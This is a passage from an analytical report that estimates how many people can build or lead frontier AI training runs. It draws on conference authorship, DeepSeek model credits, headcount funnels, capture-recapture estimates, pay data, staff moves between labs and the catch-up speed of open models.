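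China's lead is therefore largest among people who publish anything on AI. Among NeurIPS authors it shrinks to 41% for China against 34% for the United States, and among people with AI jobs it disappears. In 2022, the latest year for which MacroPolo counted conference-talk authors separately, far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country. MacroPolo noticed a similar effect in studies based on citations, where China's share grows as the threshold drops and more papers are included. If the pattern continued up to the people who train frontier models, the American share would be higher still, but conference data can't show whether it does, because so many of those people don't appear in it.

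### Builders who do not publish

Some of the skills needed for a frontier training run rarely lead to a conference paper. Reviewers look for new ideas or results, and an engineer who finds a faulty chip before it spoils a month of training has neither to submit. A tracker based on NeurIPS papers could miss all eight people whom OpenAI credited with hardware correctness on GPT-4, and its data would not reveal the omission.

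Counting conference papers can also miss people who have ideas worth publishing but whose employers would rather keep them secret. The Economist's journalists raise this problem about their own data, noting that America's leading talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, whereas Chinese developers tend to release their models and may be readier to publish. Chinese academics also often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. The Hoover Institution (2026) could list 356 authors from the Chinese company DeepSeek because DeepSeek puts names on its papers. Over half of them have never held an affiliation outside China.

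Secrecy affects the shares by country as well as the total. If an American company stops its staff from publishing, the American share of NeurIPS authors falls even though nobody has moved or lost any skill. Nobody has measured how much of the fall since 2022 is due to this. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the American share at 46.4% in 2022 and 34.2% in 2025. Applied to the estimates of authorships, these shares imply that American-based authorships roughly doubled, from about 5,800 to 11,900, while Chinese ones rose from about 3,400 to 14,200. So American research at the conference was still growing fast, even without the papers that companies held back.

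The Economist projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. That is a reasonable forecast for NeurIPS papers, but it would be the same even if every American author who dropped out of the count had gone to train models at OpenAI.

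## Counting from model credits and staff numbers

Model credits are the closest thing to a public register of who has worked on frontier models, because they include engineers who never write conference papers. Their main weakness is that each company decides whom to list.

### The people behind DeepSeek's models

The most detailed study of model credits covers DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models came close to the best American ones in the winter of 2024–25. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the 223 names on the company's first five papers. They looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that records where authors have worked and studied, and found profiles for 211 and career histories for 201. Their June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution, added the papers on V3.2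 and V4 and raised the total to 356.

The first study found that 31 people were on all five papers, 50 on four, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 the "Key Team". The update, which covered seven papers, also found 31 people on all of them.

The V3 paper alone credits 150 people with research and engineering, two of whom also had other duties, so the count of 31 does not show that about 30 people can build a model like V3. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the study describes the 31 as drawing on "an extensive pool" of other staff. HAI is the university's institute for AI research and policy.

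The figure of 31 also depends heavily on one short author list. The paper on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model, has only 39 authors, so at most 39 people could be on all five papers. An engineer who kept the V3 training run going but didn't work on the coding model could be on four at most. Eighty-one people were on at least four, which is probably a better measure of DeepSeek's lasting core in early 2025.

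The 31 are still good evidence of continuity. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the unchanged count suggests that the same people received credit from January 2024 to April 2026. One company therefore has at least 31 people who have worked on several training efforts in a row, which is how Hugging Face's engineers think people learn the job. The credits don't show that any of them could direct a whole effort, and people can receive credit for a model after they have left the company.

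The researchers also traced the careers of 271 of these people in 2026 and found that 145 (53.5%) had only ever held positions at Chinese institutions, compared with 111 of 201 (55.2%) a year earlier. The other 85 authors have no usable record. The share would be 65% if all 85 had stayed in China and 41% if all had spent time abroad. The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range, because people without records tend to be juniors who have had little time to move.

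The core authors are more international than the rest, and only ten of the 31 never left China. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Only 80 of the authors with known careers had ever had an American affiliation, so a survey of people who had passed through American universities and companies would miss about 70% of that group.

OpenAlex's records probably contain some mistaken identities. They list current DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who train language models. They also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who made his career as an investor in China, moving back and forth between China and the United States. Many Chinese names look identical in Roman letters, so OpenAlex may have merged people with the same romanized name. Such errors would mostly add foreign jobs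 to the records of people who never left China, so the share who stayed may be higher than 53.5%.

Zegart and Johnston also tested the press's story that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. DeepSeek's median author had 249 citations in early 2025. The median for OpenAI's 265 o1 authors was 338, although a few heavily cited people raised the average to 4,403. Zegart and Johnston conclude that DeepSeek's team was more established than people had thought.

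The median author in each group had an h-index of only six or seven, meaning six or seven papers with at least that many citations each. A search for highly cited researchers would therefore miss most of the people who made these two models. By 2026 DeepSeek's median had risen to 681 citations, partly because the company's own papers were heavily cited, so some of these researchers became well known only after they had built the models.

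### Why one model has 39 names and another 3,295

DeepSeek changed its credit rules from paper to paper. Its first paper, in January 2024, has 86 authors. Its acknowledgements list another 53 people who are not authors, of whom 36 labelled data and the rest worked on business, compliance and design. Forty of the 53 became authors of later papers. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff. Those 47 people account for a little over two-fifths of the increase of 111 authors since the first paper.

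A short author list can also leave out people who did earlier work. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lists 39 authors, but the model started as a partly trained version of DeepSeek-V2, whose paper credits 156 people, and was then trained on another six trillion tokens. R1 was built on V3 in the same way. To count everyone who helped build either model from scratch, you would have to combine its author list with that of the model it started from and remove the duplicates.

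By contrast, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica article, *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*, which compares this with 260 names for OpenAI's o1 and 417 for GPT-4o. The article suggests that OpenAI is smaller and that Google's managers have very inclusive criteria for authorship. Scope also matters, since *Gemini 2.5* covers four models from two generations, which handle images and video as well as text, while the coding paper describes one specialised line of work at a much smaller company.

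The order of names in Google's author list doesn't show who contributed most. Slashdot quotes the machine-learning researcher David Ha, who points out that the initials of the first 43 authors spell a hidden message, so those authors aren't listed by contribution.

Some lists separate a smaller group from the rest. The table shows five of these lists, newest first. The DeepSeek figures come from Zegart and Johnston, and the seven leaders of o1 include Jakub Pachocki.

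| Model | Names credited | Smaller group | Share of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 194 | 18 core contributors | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 197 | 150 in research and engineering | 76% |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | 260 | 7 under "Leadership" | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, June 2024 | 39 | 4 core contributors | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 156 | 107 in research and engineering | 69% |

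These smaller groups are not equivalent, because OpenAI's seven held senior positions, while DeepSeek's core contributors may just have done most of the work on the new method. All four core contributors to the coding model were also among R1's 18, so DeepSeek seems to have relied on some of the same people for both. But R1's 18 did not have to pretrain a model, because V3 already existed.

Even the totals are uncertain. Zegart and Johnston counted 265 authors for o1, five more than the Ars Technica article gives. For R1, they found 194 distinct names in the paper and about 200 after adding those in its online listing.

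Adding author lists together can also count the same people more than once. The lists for DeepSeek's first five papers total 672 names but cover only 223 people, so the average person appears three times. Scher and colleagues avoided most of this double counting in their total of 2,708 by using only one model from each company. If V3 contributed 197 of those names, the other five models averaged about 500 each. That average is not a typical team size, because the lists follow such different rules.

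### Working down from headcounts

Another way to estimate the number of leaders, called a funnel estimate, is to multiply the companies' total staff by the share who do research, then by the share of researchers who have led a run. Its weak point is that companies publish little about either share.

Total staff is the easiest factor to estimate. Palazzolo and Muppidi's organisation chart *OpenAI*, which The Information last updated in January 2026, puts the company at roughly 4,000 employees. By March it had about 4,500 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people and relayed by Fortune (2026). The calculation here assumes 20,000 people for the whole industry: OpenAI's 4,500 plus rough allowances of 2,500 for Anthropic, 6,000 for Google DeepMind and 7,000 for all the others, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies.

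The research share is harder to estimate, partly because "researcher" can cover many different roles. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the word for any member of the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. That definition gives a higher share than counting only people who design experiments. DeepSeek's 76% comes from a credit list rather than a payroll, and it is too high for a company with a large sales force. The central assumption here is 30%, with a range of 20% to 50%.

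The credits are the only evidence for the share of people with experience of leading. The seven leaders of o1 were 2.7% of the people credited, and the 18 core contributors to R1 were 9.3%. A middle value of 5% gives 20,000 × 0.30 × 0.05, or 300 people. The next table changes one factor at a time.

| What changes | Staff | Research share | Share who have led | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 20,000 | 30% | 5% | 300 |
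| Fewer staff | 13,000 | 30% | 5% | 195 |
| More staff | 30,000 | 30% | 5% | 450 |
| Narrow view of research | 20,000 | 20% | 5% | 200 |
| Broad view of research | 20,000 | 50% | 5% | 500 |
| Few leaders, as at o1 | 20,000 | 30% | 2.7% | about 160 |
| Many leaders, as at R1 | 20,000 | 30% | 9.3% | about 560 |
| All three low | 13,000 | 20% | 2.7% | about 70 |
| All three high | 30,000 | 50% | 9.3% | about 1,400 |

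The share who have led adds the most uncertainty, since its high value is 3.4 times its low one, compared with 2.5 times for the research share and 2.3 times for staff. Because the three factors multiply, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20. But the three assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if the errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 130 to 750. Luan's figure for leaders, just under 150, is near the bottom of that range. His group would probably exclude some of the people whom a company calls core contributors.

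The errors may not be independent. If 30% of OpenAI's current staff are researchers, it has 1,350 researchers, and about 68 of them have led a run at a 5% rate. If its 3,500 planned hires split evenly between product, engineering, research and sales, the four areas that Fortune lists, it would end up with 2,225 researchers. If none of the new hires had led a run, the share of researchers who had would fall from 5% to 3%. An estimate that updated the headcount but kept the 30% and 5% shares would give 120 leaders instead of 68. A quick rise in staff can therefore inflate a funnel estimate even if no more people have led a run.

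Stopping the funnel a step earlier gives a central estimate of 6,000 contributors, with a range of 2,600 to 15,000. Scher and colleagues' figure of about 5,000 technical staff falls within that range, but this is mild support at best because both calculations include a large allowance for companies that publish little.

You can avoid headcounts by counting teams. If ten companies are training models at or near the frontier, and each has 7 to 18 people in leading roles, there are 70 to 180 leaders at any one time. Others led earlier efforts and have since moved on. If half of each new generation's leaders are new to the role, three generations would have had twice as many leaders in total, or 140 to 360. The ten companies and the rate of turnover are assumptions, but hiring more salespeople doesn't change the estimate.

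Both methods can miscount. The funnel leaves out anyone who has left for a university, a small start-up or early retirement, as well as people who could lead but have never had the chance. It may also include people who led one narrow part of a training run, such as data collection, but couldn't direct the rest.

### Estimating the pool from overlapping lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then returning later for a second catch and counting how many have marks. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works in principle with any two lists of people.

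The first list has n1 names, the second has n2, and m names are on both. If the second list is a fair sample of the whole pool of N people, the fraction of its names that are also on the first list, m/n2, should be close to the fraction of the pool that is on the first list, n1/N. Rearranging gives N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one list has 400 names, another has 300, and 12 people are on both. Those 12 are 4% of the second list, so the first list covers about 4% of the pool, which makes the pool about 10,000 people.

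An overlap of 12 is small enough for chance to matter. Across many such pairs of lists, an average overlap anywhere from about six to 21 could easily produce a 12, and that range corresponds to a pool of between 5,700 and 19,000. The formula also tends to overestimate the pool when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Statisticians often use a version that adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which lowers the estimate in the example from 10,000 to about 9,300.

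DeepSeek's papers allow a small test on real names. The first paper has 86 authors and the coding paper has 39. Between 31 and 39 people are on both, because 31 are on all five papers. The formula gives a pool of 86 to 108 people. A month before the coding paper, DeepSeek credited 107 people with research and engineering on V2. The estimate is at worst a fifth too low, which is good for a method that uses only two short lists.

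The estimate does worse against all 156 people credited with V2, which is reasonable because the first paper's author list did not include annotators or business staff. A capture–recapture estimate covers only the kind of people who could have been on the lists. The test was also easy, since both lists came from one company within six months.

Across the whole industry, the method has two large biases that push in opposite directions. One is that prominent people are likely to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too small. Suppose a pool of 10,000 included 1,000 well-known people who each had a 30% chance of being on any list, while the other 9,000 each had a 2% chance. Each list would have about 480 names, and about 94 people would be on both. The formula would then estimate a pool of roughly 2,500, about a quarter of the true number.

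Comparing rival companies creates the opposite bias. Almost nobody works for two of them at once, so credits for models of the same date will share hardly any names, even if the pool is small. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's o1, both from December 2024, list 197 and 260 names. If they shared one name, the formula would put the pool at 51,220, and the match might well be two people with the same name. Lists from different years would share more names, because some staff change jobs, but people also join and leave the field between the lists.

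Errors in matching names also distort the estimate. If two of the 12 shared names in the earlier example each belonged to two different people, the true overlap would be ten and the estimate would rise from 10,000 to 12,000. If initials or unusual spellings had instead hidden three matches, the overlap would be 15 and the estimate would fall to 8,000. Mistakes like these seem to be common, since Zegart and Johnston's data include authors listed as "B. Zhang" and "Y. Q. Wang".

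One way to correct the bias from prominent people is to estimate each group separately and add the results. In the imaginary pool of 10,000, the estimates would be 300 × 300 / 90 = 1,000 for the well-known people and 180 × 180 / 3.6 = 9,000 for the rest. The total is exactly right, but 3.6 is an average overlap. A real overlap might be three or four names, and the second estimate would be 10,800 with three and 8,100 with four. A third list also helps, because it lets statisticians check whether people on one list are more likely than others to be on another.

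The choice of lists matters more than the formula. Conference authors and model credits are a better pair than the credits of two rival companies, because one person can easily be both a conference author and credited on a model. But employers influence both lists, since a company that keeps its staff's research secret may also leave their names off its model credits. Those people would have almost no chance of being on either list, and the overlap between the lists would not reveal them.

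## How few employers hold the skill, and how it leaves with people

A few thousand contributors would be easier to monitor at three companies than at three hundred. You can't tell from model credits how many employers these people are spread across, because companies have such different rules for authorship. If you added up the names on *Gemini 2.5*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-V3, Google would appear to employ 88% of the people who build frontier models. Headcounts are cruder, since they include lawyers and sales staff, but they measure the same thing at every company.

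### Shares of staff and of hiring

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that it had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Outside estimates were much lower. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeats Fortune's figure of "more than 2,500", which came out after the filing. The funnel estimate of 300 leaders also assumed 2,500 employees at Anthropic, and using 5,300 instead would raise that estimate to about 340.

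OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026. If we assume, as in the funnel, that Google DeepMind has roughly 6,000 staff and employers outside the three largest have roughly 7,000, the industry has 22,800 staff and the three largest employ 69% of them. If the other employers had 14,000, the three largest would employ 53%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated:

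N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If the "everyone else" group consists of seven companies with 1,000 staff each, N is 5.7. Fourteen companies with 500 each would raise it only to 5.9. By this measure, the staff are about as concentrated as they would be if split equally among six employers.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, searched job titles and descriptions for AI keywords and counted moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most took in 55.8% of the people who left AI jobs for another company in 2010, and 73.0% in 2022. Hiring outside AI was even more concentrated, with the top 10% taking in about 83%.

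They also estimated how much a company's past hiring helps it hire more people. In their model, the rate at which a company attracts people is proportional to the number it has already attracted, raised to a power. For AI jobs in the United States the power is 1.046, so a company that has hired ten times as many people as a rival would attract people about 11 times as fast. Outside AI the power is 0.965, and the same company would attract people about nine times as fast.

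These results cover a much broader workforce than the people who train frontier models. The American network for 2022 contains 2,255 companies, and the ten most central include JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. The data also stop in 2022 and leave out moves between the three regions, such as one from Google in California to a start-up in Paris. They are more useful for judging how easily a leading employer can lose its place. On average, 72.6% of the most central American companies in AI hiring were still in that group a year later, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work.

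### A few employers or a few people

Skill could be concentrated in a few companies and still be spread evenly among their staff. It could also belong mainly to a few dozen exceptional people scattered across many companies. An inspector would have to monitor the companies' offices in the first case and individuals in the second.

In *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Fletcher and Khan, business researchers at the University of Salford in England, drew a network of about 60 people in leading roles and the roughly 40 organisations they had worked for, founded or funded. OpenAI is at the centre, with more arrivals and departures than any other organisation. Many of its early researchers came from Google Brain, the team that produced the Transformer. Fletcher and Khan conclude that nearly every significant frontier model has an intellectual lineage that runs through OpenAI.

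The preprint's network is weaker evidence of concentration than it looks, because it covers 60 hand-picked people, and a network of well-known Silicon Valley careers is bound to have OpenAI near its centre. The three founders of the French company Mistral came from Google DeepMind and Meta. More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers have only ever worked in China. The preprint also contains some factual errors, such as the claim that Meta acquired the data company Scale AI, when Meta bought a large minority stake.

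The same event can affect the two kinds of concentration very differently. On 5 August 2026 Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left Google to found Discovery Loop, a company that wants to automate research. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both co-leads of Google's Gemini models were among them. Four people are less than 0.1% of 6,000 staff, so the departure barely affects Google's share of the industry. But if all four were among the 150 people whom David Luan would trust with a giant compute budget, 2.7% of that group left Google in a day.

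### Why a small edge in skill earns a fortune

The case that frontier AI skill is concentrated in very few people rests largely on pay. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives rough figures of about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher in AI and more than $30 million for the best-paid researchers at frontier companies, at least 600 times as much. It argues that pay could differ this much even if the best-paid researchers were only slightly better than the others.

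The argument uses what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, which arises only when one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. A plumber can work on only one sink at a time, whereas an actor's film can play on any number of screens. In American pay data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

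Frontier AI meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Companies can't easily make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them, because they are short of compute for experiments. If a company can run only a few large experiments at a time, it needs people who know which ones are worth running.

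Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments. A very good researcher gets insights from two of the ten, and a superstar gets them from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all find the same two insights.

To illustrate the effect on pay with invented numbers, suppose that each insight is worth $50 million a year and that very good researchers will work for $1 million. The company earns $100 million from the insights of one very good researcher and nothing extra from a second. A superstar's insights earn it $150 million, so it would do better to hire the superstar than a very good researcher at any salary below $51 million. The superstar could therefore earn almost 51 times as much for being one and a half times as productive. If the company's market grew fourfold, the limit would rise to $201 million even if nobody's ability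 changed.

The premium depends on the shortage of compute. If the company could run enough experiments for a second very good researcher to find the third insight, it could get all three for $2 million, and nobody would pay the superstar $51 million.

Real budgets are large enough for this to work. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. Someone whose judgement made that spending 2% more productive would have been worth $90 million that year. The market is also growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. An improvement that raised revenue by 1% would have been worth $46 million in the first period and $350 million in the second.

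Competition raises the price further. If companies believe that the first to automate large parts of human work will take most of the profit, they will pay a lot for a small gain in speed, perhaps more than the gain is worth to society. Epoch AI compares this to the large sums that high-frequency traders spend to trade slightly faster.

### What the offers show about scarcity

In July 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence lab. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports packages of up to $300 million over four years, partly to compensate people for shares they gave up by leaving their old employers. Meta hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion but joined Meta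 a few months later. Microsoft, too, hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and Elon Musk's xAI hired more than a dozen from Meta.

If the superstar model is right, these offers show that employers think people with an extra edge are rare, not that only a handful of people could do the work. In the example above, anyone who finds two insights can do the job, and the company could build a good model with such people alone. But if thousands of people had the extra edge, a company could turn down one who asked for $300 million and hire the next. Epoch AI makes a similar point in a footnote, that another superstar adds less value when there are already many.

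Pay also rewards things other than skill. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Employers may misjudge how much individual quality matters. A 100-to-1 pay gap could therefore reflect a skill gap anywhere from slight to enormous.

Pay for less famous staff is a better guide to the supply of contributors. Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers run from $350,000 to $850,000, and it had more than 600 open jobs when it filed its prospectus, according to The Free Press Journal. Many of those jobs have nothing to do with training models. Shares can multiply the salaries, but they are still a small fraction of what Meta offered its stars. The prospectus calls competition for staff exceptionally intense, but that document lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, by the count in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus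 by the head-spinning numbers*.

The best test of scarcity is what happens to a company when its top people leave, and this has happened to OpenAI at least twice. By Fletcher and Khan's account, a group of senior staff left between December 2020 and February 2021 to found Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research; Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper; and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out how a model's performance improves with its size, data and compute. Both groups were able to reach the frontier after the split, OpenAI with GPT-4 and Anthropic with Claude.

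In late 2024 OpenAI lost the people who led post-training for GPT-4o, and it released GPT-5 while they were away. These cases suggest that a large lab can replace even its leaders, given time and money. They don't show how much faster OpenAI would have moved if everyone had stayed. OpenAI wanted some of the post-training leaders back, and three returned in January 2026.

### Moves between the large labs

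*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports on a 2025 analysis of technology workers' careers by the venture capital firm SignalFire. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If these ratios compare numbers of people rather than rates, part of the difference may come from company size, since a larger company has more people to lose.

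When someone moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the total number of skilled people doesn't change, and that person still works for one of the three largest employers. The move spreads OpenAI's methods, though, so repeated moves make the large labs more alike and each easier to replace, without bringing the skill to other employers.

Employers try to slow these departures. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months and pays their normal salaries in the meantime. This reduces the number of people active in the field, though those who are barred still know how to train a model. Their knowledge does become less current, since a competitor that trains a new model every quarter will finish four in a year. OpenAI has relied more on money, offering some staff bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in shares, to stop them from joining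 a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

A company can appear to have high retention even when few of its staff have been there long. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median Anthropic employee had been there about nine months, which he attributes to rapid hiring. If staff numbers grow at a steady rate and nobody leaves, median tenure equals the time it takes for staff to double. His estimate implies that roughly 2,650 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had arrived since the start of 2026. Many will have brought experience from elsewhere, but Anthropic's share of the industry's staff probably overstates its share of people who have worked on several frontier runs.

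Fletcher and Khan find that Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI, and Thinking Machines' founders an average of three to four. They conclude that every frontier company is in constant flux. But their sample includes only people who left, so it excludes those like Jakub Pachocki, who stayed and rose to the top.

### Start-ups led by former lab staff

Researchers who leave the large labs increasingly start their own companies, which the press calls neolabs. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. The table shows five of the best known, with their positions in the second half of 2026.

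| Start-up | Led by | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | $8 billion raised | Plans a single product, a safe superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | $2 billion raised at a $12 billion valuation | Offers Tinker, a tool for adapting models |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | About $1 billion raised | Researching alternatives to models that predict text |
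| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | $5 billion valuation | Added six "cofounders" in September |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | $1.2 billion raised | 43 staff in December |

The figures for AMI Labs come from Ámbito's *Neolabs*, and those for Ineffable come from Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Ineffable, Silver's company, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods that DeepMind used for game-playing programs. Its new cofounders came from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and a venture capital firm.

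When senior people leave for start-ups, the skill becomes less concentrated by employer, but usually only a little, because few of them go to any one company. According to a machine-written forecast from FutureSearch, Safe Superintelligence has two people with senior experience at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Discovery Loop has four, Ineffable has four or five, and Thinking Machines has between five and nine. By the same forecast, Reflection, which trained Beam, has few such people among its roughly 320 employees. The forecast is a rough guide at best, but the small numbers are plausible.

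People who leave a large lab for a start-up may not stay there. Fletcher and Khan name seven people in the founding group of Thinking Machines, all from OpenAI. Tulloch left for Meta, and in January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI together, about fifteen months after the company began to form. Four of the seven had then gone back to large employers, so the start-up had spread OpenAI's skill only briefly. Similarly, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI and returned in 2024 after a deal between the two companies.

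The start-ups also have far less compute than the companies their founders left. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025. At that rate, the $23 billion raised by all 29 neolabs would last about three years, and Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion about two months. Dean (2026) says in *Our Seed Round* that his company already runs experiments on a scale comparable with much larger organisations, but he gives no figures. Most of these founders could direct a frontier training run if someone supplied the chips. Until someone does, their departures spread the skill among employers much more than they spread the compute needed to use it.

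Large companies also keep a stake in what their former staff do. Alphabet, Google's parent, invested in Discovery Loop. According to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind's top researchers* (2026), Google will also provide the startup with cloud computing and collaborate with it on research. Discovery Loop counts as a separate employer in any measure of concentration, but a monitor might find that much of its work runs on Google's machines.

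Departures are sometimes blamed for trouble that started earlier. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Google had planned to release its main new Gemini model in June but still hadn't when the four founders left in August. Their departure may have made the delay worse, but it can't have caused the missed deadline unless they had stopped working on the model months before.

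A start-up can also become a giant and concentrate the industry again. Anthropic began as a small group of former OpenAI staff, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). It now recruits from OpenAI and DeepMind, which once recruited from universities in much the same way.

Some people leave frontier work altogether. Miles Wang left OpenAI in July 2026 to start a drug-discovery company (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of racing towards superintelligence, and now plans to work for a non-profit. A count of contributors would still include him, even though he no longer does frontier work.

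## How published methods and AI research agents widen the pool

Someone who stopped frontier work today could still direct the training of a model as good as today's best. Within two years the best models would be much better, so that ability would no longer make them a leader, and many more people would have learned to build a model like today's. The number of people who can reach a fixed level of capability can therefore grow even when the number who can lead at the frontier does not.

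Suppose everyone had the chips they needed. Perhaps 150 people, David Luan's figure, could lead the training of a model as good as the best one. Suppose also that 1,000 people could lead the training of a model no more than a year behind the best, and 5,000 a model no more than two years behind (both invented figures). When a company first reached some level, only the 150 could match it. A year later 1,000 people could, and after two years 5,000 could, a 33-fold increase, even if there were never more than 150 leaders.

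A government that wants to know who might first build an AI with some new ability should count the leading developers. If it fears one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it has to count everyone who can build an AI capable enough to have it.

### How fast an old level gets cheaper

The best evidence on the delay comes from models with open weights, which anyone can download. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap is 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI calculation gave three months and 7 points. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the gap has ranged from roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1. It warns that the true gap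 could be different because the index uses simple test set-ups instead of the coding tools that companies train their models to use.

The later models also tend to need less compute to reach a similar score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0 on the index, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth as many. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 15 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the compute, so matching GPT-4 would take even less.

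Open weights let far more people use a capability than can build it. Anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 and adapts it to a new task has a model close to GPT-5, but may not know how to pretrain one. Counts of people who can reproduce a model leave these users out.

### Copying from richer rivals

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth as much compute as frontier companies can keep up with them. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to keep up: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the output of their models.

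Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can invent faster than richer ones. A shortage of chips pushes them towards efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But testing an idea takes compute, and some inventions, including the Transformer, save more compute as training runs get bigger. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

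Copying is more promising because the copier can skip many of the inventor's failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release with little public information. The AlphaFold 2 example is better evidence about people than about companies, since the academics had no frontier employer to learn from.

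Copying takes time, and a richer company gets further ahead while a copier's training run is still going. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on them than on final training runs. Rich companies also copy from poorer ones, especially those that publish their models. Epoch AI concludes that copying is unlikely to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

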